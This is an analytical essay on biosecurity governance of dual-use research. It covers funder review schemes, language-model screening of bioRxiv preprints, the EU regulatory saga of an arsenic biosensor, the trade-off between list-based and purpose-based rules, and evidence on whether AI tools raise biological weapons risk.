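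In their joint evidence, Hobson and colleagues report that funders, including two British research councils and the European Union's Horizon 2020 programme, have embraced responsible research and innovation (RRI), but that its biosecurity element is "rarely overt". An applicant could therefore write thoughtfully about public benefit and engagement without asking who might misuse the results. Hobson and colleagues recommend tying RRI programmes more closely to the government's work on biosecurity, and assessing projects throughout their lives as well as at the start.

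Smith and Kamradt-Scott (2014) argue in *Antipodal Biosecurity?* that this assessment should not be left to scientists or their universities. They compare scientists to other special interest groups, which also prefer to regulate themselves, and say governments should make independent review a condition of public funding. Many life scientists depend on public grants, so governments have leverage, and they can use it before the research produces any results. Reviewers should include social scientists as well as biologists, because how much risk to accept is partly a political question.

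They also argue that the burden would be small. NIH was funding more than 50,000 projects a year, and fewer than 800 of them involved an agent covered by the US policy of the time. It classed ten as DURC. However, those figures are based on a short list of agents. The 2026 policy has no such list, so many more scientists will have to check whether it applies to them.

Most of this is compatible with Sundaram's view, because funding conditions influence research while it is still an idea. But Smith and Kamradt-Scott want someone other than the scientists to make the decision, which better education would not achieve.

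NTI's *Guidance for Assessing Biosecurity and Biosafety Risks* shows what a funder could do in practice. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a non-profit organisation, developed it with a group of funders called the International Bio Funders' Compact. Funders apply it only to proposals that they have already shortlisted on scientific merit:

- A quick screen picks out work on pathogens known to cause epidemics or pandemics, work that could make an agent capable of large-scale harm, and work on agents whose risk nobody knows. Other laboratory proposals go through the funder's normal checks.
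- A detailed assessment then weighs how much harm the work could do, and how likely that is, against its benefits. It includes asking whether a safer experiment could answer the same question, or whether the same money could do as much for public health in another way.
- If the funder still wants to support the project, it checks the laboratory's safety and security measures. The team also needs a plan for handling sensitive findings before publication, and another for pausing work and telling the funder if something unexpectedly dangerous turns up.

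Applicants whose research could cause widespread harm must also show that they will work safely, that they have reduced the remaining risk, that no safer research could achieve the same public health goals, and that substantial benefits are likely in the near term, with a plausible plan to share them fairly around the world. The last requirement partly answers Eyal and his colleagues, but it is very demanding. The 2011 bird flu experiments might well have failed it, because their benefits for surveillance and vaccine planning were uncertain and some way off.

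The guidance also gives funders a way to reward good research culture. NTI tells them to consider an institution's safety record, the experience of its safety staff and whether employees know about the hazards. A university that wanted the grant would then have a financial reason to provide the training that Sundaram recommends. But the guidance is voluntary, and some members of the Compact may not endorse it. The funder also still judges a project it already likes, and outside consultation is optional, so this is not the independent review that Smith and Kamradt-Scott had in mind.

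### Journals and preprint servers

Sundaram proposes no role for journals. Her chapter mentions Silja Voeneky's point about moratoriums that journals enforce only in a footnote, and the closest the main text comes to proposing one is the NeurIPS impact statement.

A journal's refusal matters less if the authors can publish elsewhere. Biologists now often post papers on preprint servers, which make them public before peer review. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes existing measures for flagging DURC in publications as weak, and largely ineffective for preprints. In a scheme that journals piloted from 2017 to 2019, authors described any DURC oversight in a free-text box, from which editors learned little about how anyone had assessed the risk.

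The researchers collected 52,713 preprints posted in 2024 and 2025 on bioRxiv, the main preprint server for biology. They searched these for terms from official control lists and found 2,361 matches. A language model, GPT-4.1, then scored the titles and abstracts of the 1,000 most recent matches against 17 criteria, such as whether the work might change which hosts a pathogen can infect. It flagged 232, of which 114 met at least one of the criteria for dual-use research of concern (DURC). If the remaining matches were flagged at the same rate, about 1% of all the preprints would be flagged.

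A flagged paper isn't necessarily dangerous, because the model had no access to methods sections and no panel of experts checked its scores on a large scale. The number of flags also depends heavily on which model does the scoring: a second model gave the same 1,000 preprints an average score of 0.19 out of 5, compared with 1.16 from GPT-4.1. Still, the study shows that a server could cheaply pick out a small share of papers for a person to read. Sharma and colleagues suggest that servers monitor titles and abstracts this way, and that access to the riskiest methods be controlled while summaries stay open.

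Journals still have some power over academics, because a preprint helps a career less than a journal article does. But Smith and Kamradt-Scott consider publication the least practical point to intervene, since scientists share their findings in many forms while a project is under way.

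## Can rules built on lists keep up with new biotechnology and AI?

Sundaram's most detailed criticism of formal rules draws on her own work helping to develop an arsenic biosensor. *Synthetic biology regulation in Europe* (Sundaram, Ajioka and Molloy, 2023) describes how EU law on genetically modified organisms coped with several new products, including the biosensor. The paper is about safety, meaning the harm an engineered organism might do if it escaped. It does not discuss misuse, so any lesson for DURC lists is an inference.

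### The arsenic biosensor

Since 1990, EU law has sorted work with engineered organisms into two categories. "Contained use" takes place inside a defined facility, usually a laboratory. "Deliberate release" means putting an organism into the environment without specific measures to contain it. Each category has its own directive, a law that member states put into effect through national rules. The split suited the technology of the time, when researchers kept engineered microbes indoors and tested engineered crops in fields.

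The biosensor was a plastic device for testing well water in Nepal. It held a harmless bacterium long used in laboratories and fermented foods. The team had altered the bacterium to detect arsenic and weakened it so that it could not persist outdoors. A filter with pores too small for the bacteria to pass through kept them inside, and the hard outer case sealed itself after the user added water. The team wanted British approval before using the device in Nepal, which had no suitable rules. They also knew that researchers from rich countries had harmed people in poorer ones by testing unregulated technologies there.

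They met the two British authorities responsible, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), which covers contained use, and the environment department (Defra), which covers deliberate release. Those at the meetings thought "deliberate release" was the wrong category for a device built to prevent a release. But the rules for contained use are written for laboratories. Even the lowest level requires things nobody testing a village well would have, including protective clothing, a work surface that is easy to clean and an autoclave, which sterilises equipment with steam.

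On the authorities' advice, the team looked more closely at the contained-use directive and found a possible third route. Part C of the directive's Annex II is a list of micro-organisms that are exempt when used under containment, provided they meet safety criteria. The list was empty then and still was when Sundaram and her co-authors wrote their paper.

In 2013 the UK's scientific committee on genetic modification examined the team's application and was satisfied with the containment. HSE passed it to the European Commission's health department. After eight months of trying to get an answer, the applicants learned that they had to submit it again. Officials then gave them guidance written for a directive that was no longer in force. Although the biosensor was neither food nor animal feed, the revised application went to the European Food Safety Authority (EFSA), which had a standing committee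 on modified organisms. Six months later EFSA reviewed it and asked for more information. Nobody knew whether a favourable opinion would be enough to put the bacterium on the list, or whether every member state would also have to agree.

The grant ran out during the wait, and the uncertainty counted against renewing it. The team dispersed, and work moved to a version that used cell machinery but no living organism. No authority had ever refused permission, but Sundaram and colleagues recall that "nobody was comfortable to take responsibility for approval". This is the applicants' account, and the officials might describe events differently.

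Regulators did fit other projects into the two categories. A German team with a similar biosensor fitted out a van as a mobile laboratory and got approval for contained use, though only trained scientists could run the tests. Colorifix, a company Ajioka co-founded, uses engineered microbes to dye textiles. Its first licence for a dye house in Portugal took more than eight months, but the next two took about a month each. In both cases officials had a recognisable facility to approve, whereas the other biosensor was supposed to work without one.

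Sundaram and her co-authors call the biosensor a "contained release" and propose that regulators treat containment as a spectrum. Developers would have a single point of entry, and at least one regulator could review every degree of containment. These changes to the review process seem more important to me than the new label, because the biosensor already had a legal route to exemption but no official had clear authority to use it.

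### What has changed since

The difficulty continued after the project ended. In the European Commission's *Report from the Commission on the experience of Member States* (2026), which covers 2022 to 2024, the Netherlands reported trouble distinguishing contained use from deliberate release when engineered microbes serve as biosensors. Sweden was unsure how to apply the rules to mobile laboratories, the solution that had worked for the German team. The Commission mentions no organisms added to the exemption list.

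The EU is now changing the other directive, on deliberate release. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Directive of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) acknowledges that lawmakers designed it mainly for plants. Sundaram and her co-authors counted 1,601 trial permits, of which 915 were for plants and all but one of the rest were for clinical trials of medicines.

The Commission has proposed a faster procedure for "low-risk" micro-organisms, which would have to meet EFSA's general safety standards and carry no added genes of concern, such as those for toxins. Approvals for all modified micro-organisms would last indefinitely. A bacterium like the one in the biosensor might well qualify as low-risk, but the proposal would not create a category between release and containment or change the contained-use directive.

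Member states agreed their position in June, according to Euronews' *EU ministers reach consensus on Biotech Act directive* (2026). Parliament has since backed a more cautious version. *GM microbes* (2026), by Save Our Seeds, a group that campaigns against the changes, reports that members voted to keep safeguards including environmental monitoring of every authorised microbe and a review of each approval after ten years. Negotiations on the final text are due to begin on 7 December 2026.

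The industry wants to go further. EuropaBio's *Unlocking the potential of genetically modified microbial products in Europe* (2026) calls for one regulation covering both contained use and deliberate release, which is closer to what Sundaram and her co-authors proposed. Critics of looser rules reply that microbes multiply quickly and can pass genes to other species, in ecosystems that scientists barely understand. Those risks are a good reason to examine each product's containment closely, but not to leave an applicant without a decision.

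In England, the Genetic Technology (Precision Breeding) Act 2023 eased the rules for some gene-edited plants and animals. It does not cover micro-organisms, so it would not have helped the biosensor.

### Does the lesson apply to dangerous research?

Lists of dual-use research of concern (DURC) have a similar weakness, because their writers can name only the agents and methods they know about. Sundaram and her co-authors point out that regulators often compare an engineered organism with its parent, which works less well as scientists learn to build whole genomes. An organism with no obvious parent may also match no name on a list of pathogens.

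However, the European categories delayed a biosensor that was probably safe, whereas an outdated DURC list lets a dangerous experiment go ahead without review. Regulators could solve the first problem by approving unusual cases more readily, but to solve the second they would have to stop some cases that the rules don't mention. The biosensor's delay is therefore a poor argument for relaxing controls on pathogen research.

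The exemption list could have solved the team's problem if anyone had known how to add a name to it, so the case doesn't show that lists are useless either. The lesson that applies best to DURC is that someone needs the authority, and a deadline, to decide unforeseen cases.

Lists also have advantages. A scientist working with baker's yeast can check a list of dangerous agents in a minute and get on with the experiment. The EU's contained-use rules save effort by sorting work into four classes of risk. Laboratories need consent for every use in the top two classes and none for the lowest. Twenty-nine countries reported no accidents under these rules from 2022 to 2024, although the directive counts only significant, potentially hazardous releases as accidents.

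Broad definitions cover more research, but they lead to disputes over scope, like the one over the 2026 US policy, and many more people have to interpret them. Checking projects could also take considerable time. Smith and Kamradt-Scott give a figure of 50,000 NIH projects a year. If the lead scientist on each spent two hours checking it, the total would be about 100,000 hours, or nearly 60 people working full time for a year.

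Uncertainty can also distort research. Sundaram and her co-authors worry that biologists will choose designs that are easier to get approved over ones that are safer or work better. Vague DURC rules could similarly lead careful scientists to abandon useful borderline projects, while less careful ones decide that the rules don't apply to them.

### Banning a purpose

The BTWC bans a purpose rather than a list of items, so it applies even to technologies that nobody had imagined when diplomats negotiated it. Under this general purpose criterion, the same bacterium can be legal in a vaccine laboratory and illegal in a weapons programme. In her article on AI, Sundaram stresses that under the criterion it does not matter whether someone used AI to develop a weapon.

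But a test of purpose does little to govern DURC, which by definition has a good purpose. The 2011 bird flu experiments would have passed such a test, because the danger lay in accidents and misuse by others.

Even for weapons, someone has to find the suspicious work and establish what it is for, and the BTWC's lack of verification makes that hard. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the same criterion with a list. It bans any toxic chemical intended for a prohibited use, and separately lists chemicals that states must declare and inspectors can check. An unlisted chemical weapon is therefore still illegal, and inspectors can use the list to decide where to start looking.

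### Keeping rules up to date

Regulators also have to decide when to act. The Collingridge dilemma, which David Collingridge described in 1980, is that a technology is easiest to control when people know least about its effects. By the time they understand the effects, changing the technology is difficult and expensive. The EU's two categories became similarly hard to change because officials built separate departments and committees around them.

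In her 2023 chapter, Sundaram answers that a diverse group of scientists should take part in policy at every stage, which she hopes will avoid a choice between too much regulation and too little. Their involvement would probably give policymakers earlier warning of problems. But scientists can't know a new technology's long-term effects either, and she doesn't explain what officials should do when the experts disagree. One option is to set a fixed review date, as in the European Parliament's ten-year review, which would make officials reconsider an approval once they knew more. The Commission's indefinite approvals would instead rely on someone noticing a problem.

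In their 2022 submission, Hobson and colleagues, including Sundaram, warned that "a static rulebook will quickly become redundant" and offered a more practical plan for a national body to coordinate biosecurity. A steering committee would set up working groups on new technologies, and an outreach office would work with universities and industry. One of the body's first tasks would be to develop ways of assessing research projects from start to finish, because an experiment can produce a dangerous result that nobody expected when it began.

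They also wanted regular horizon scanning, a structured search for developments that might soon matter. In the method they describe, experts investigate and discuss a question, then make estimates that the organisers combine. The Cambridge groups behind the submission had run 26 scans on various subjects but gave no figures on how often these had correctly predicted a problem.

The government had already rejected a parliamentary committee's call for a national biosecurity centre, and its 2023 Biological Security Strategy did not create one. In the strategy, the government did promise a "Biothreats Radar" to monitor threats and the Biosecurity Leadership Council, which Sundaram later joined. These partly match the submission's requests for horizon scanning and outside expertise, but other groups had made similar proposals, so it is hard to say how much influence the submission had. The council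 only advises, which is much weaker than assessing projects throughout their lives.

### AI and biological weapons

AI makes it harder for lists to keep up because software can propose molecules and organisms that have no name yet. Sundaram warns against treating AI as if it had "near-magical qualities". She wants any claim about its dangers to specify the tool, the person using it and the stage of the work. A chatbot that explains biology to a beginner poses a different problem from a specialised design program used by a trained team.

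Sundaram thinks AI is likely to help most with design, but a design still needs repeated laboratory testing. Weapons developers also need tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and that written instructions don't fully convey, so a chatbot's instructions are unlikely to be enough. She doesn't assume this barrier will last, since interactive training and laboratory automation could both weaken it.

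Sundaram relies partly on a March 2025 report by the US National Academies, *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences*. Its expert committee judged that AI tools could already help design biological molecules, including toxins, but could not yet design a new virus or modify a known pathogen to make it more harmful. The committee knew of no datasets adequate for training a model to do so.

Part of that assessment was soon out of date. In September 2025, King and colleagues reported in *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models* that they had used AI to design complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and that some of the viruses worked in the laboratory. The viruses do not infect people, and a skilled team had to build and test them. The result weakens the committee's view of what AI can design, but it is consistent with Sundaram's point about physical testing.

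Her argument about tacit knowledge has held up better so far. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomised trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. AI assistance made no significant difference to whether participants completed a core set of biology tasks. The trial can't rule out a small benefit, and it offers little evidence about people with laboratory training. It also used models from mid-2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones.

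Developers' own assessments are less reassuring. The AI company Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached the lower of its risk thresholds, which concerns help with known types of chemical or biological weapon (*System Card: Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). In November 2026 it judged that a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.2, had not crossed the higher threshold, for novel weapons. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz agreed in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), but doubted that such tests would give warning of a sudden jump in ability. A company's decision to treat a model as dangerous is partly a precaution, so it doesn't contradict the trial.

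Sundaram adds that capability is only part of the risk, because somebody must also want to use a biological weapon. She suggests that AI-generated propaganda could make such weapons seem useful or necessary and so weaken the norm against them. AI might also help enforce the treaties, for example by detecting an attack or identifying who was responsible.

Regulators still have to decide which AI tools to control. Under the 2026 US policy, a program that designs an organism can fall outside rules that would apply to making it. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security proposes choosing tools by their potential harm and wants governance to cover, at a minimum, AI that could make it much easier to bring back dangerous extinct viruses or create new pathogens capable of starting a pandemic. This definition would not go out of date with each new model, but someone would have to test the models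 and decide which ones meet it.
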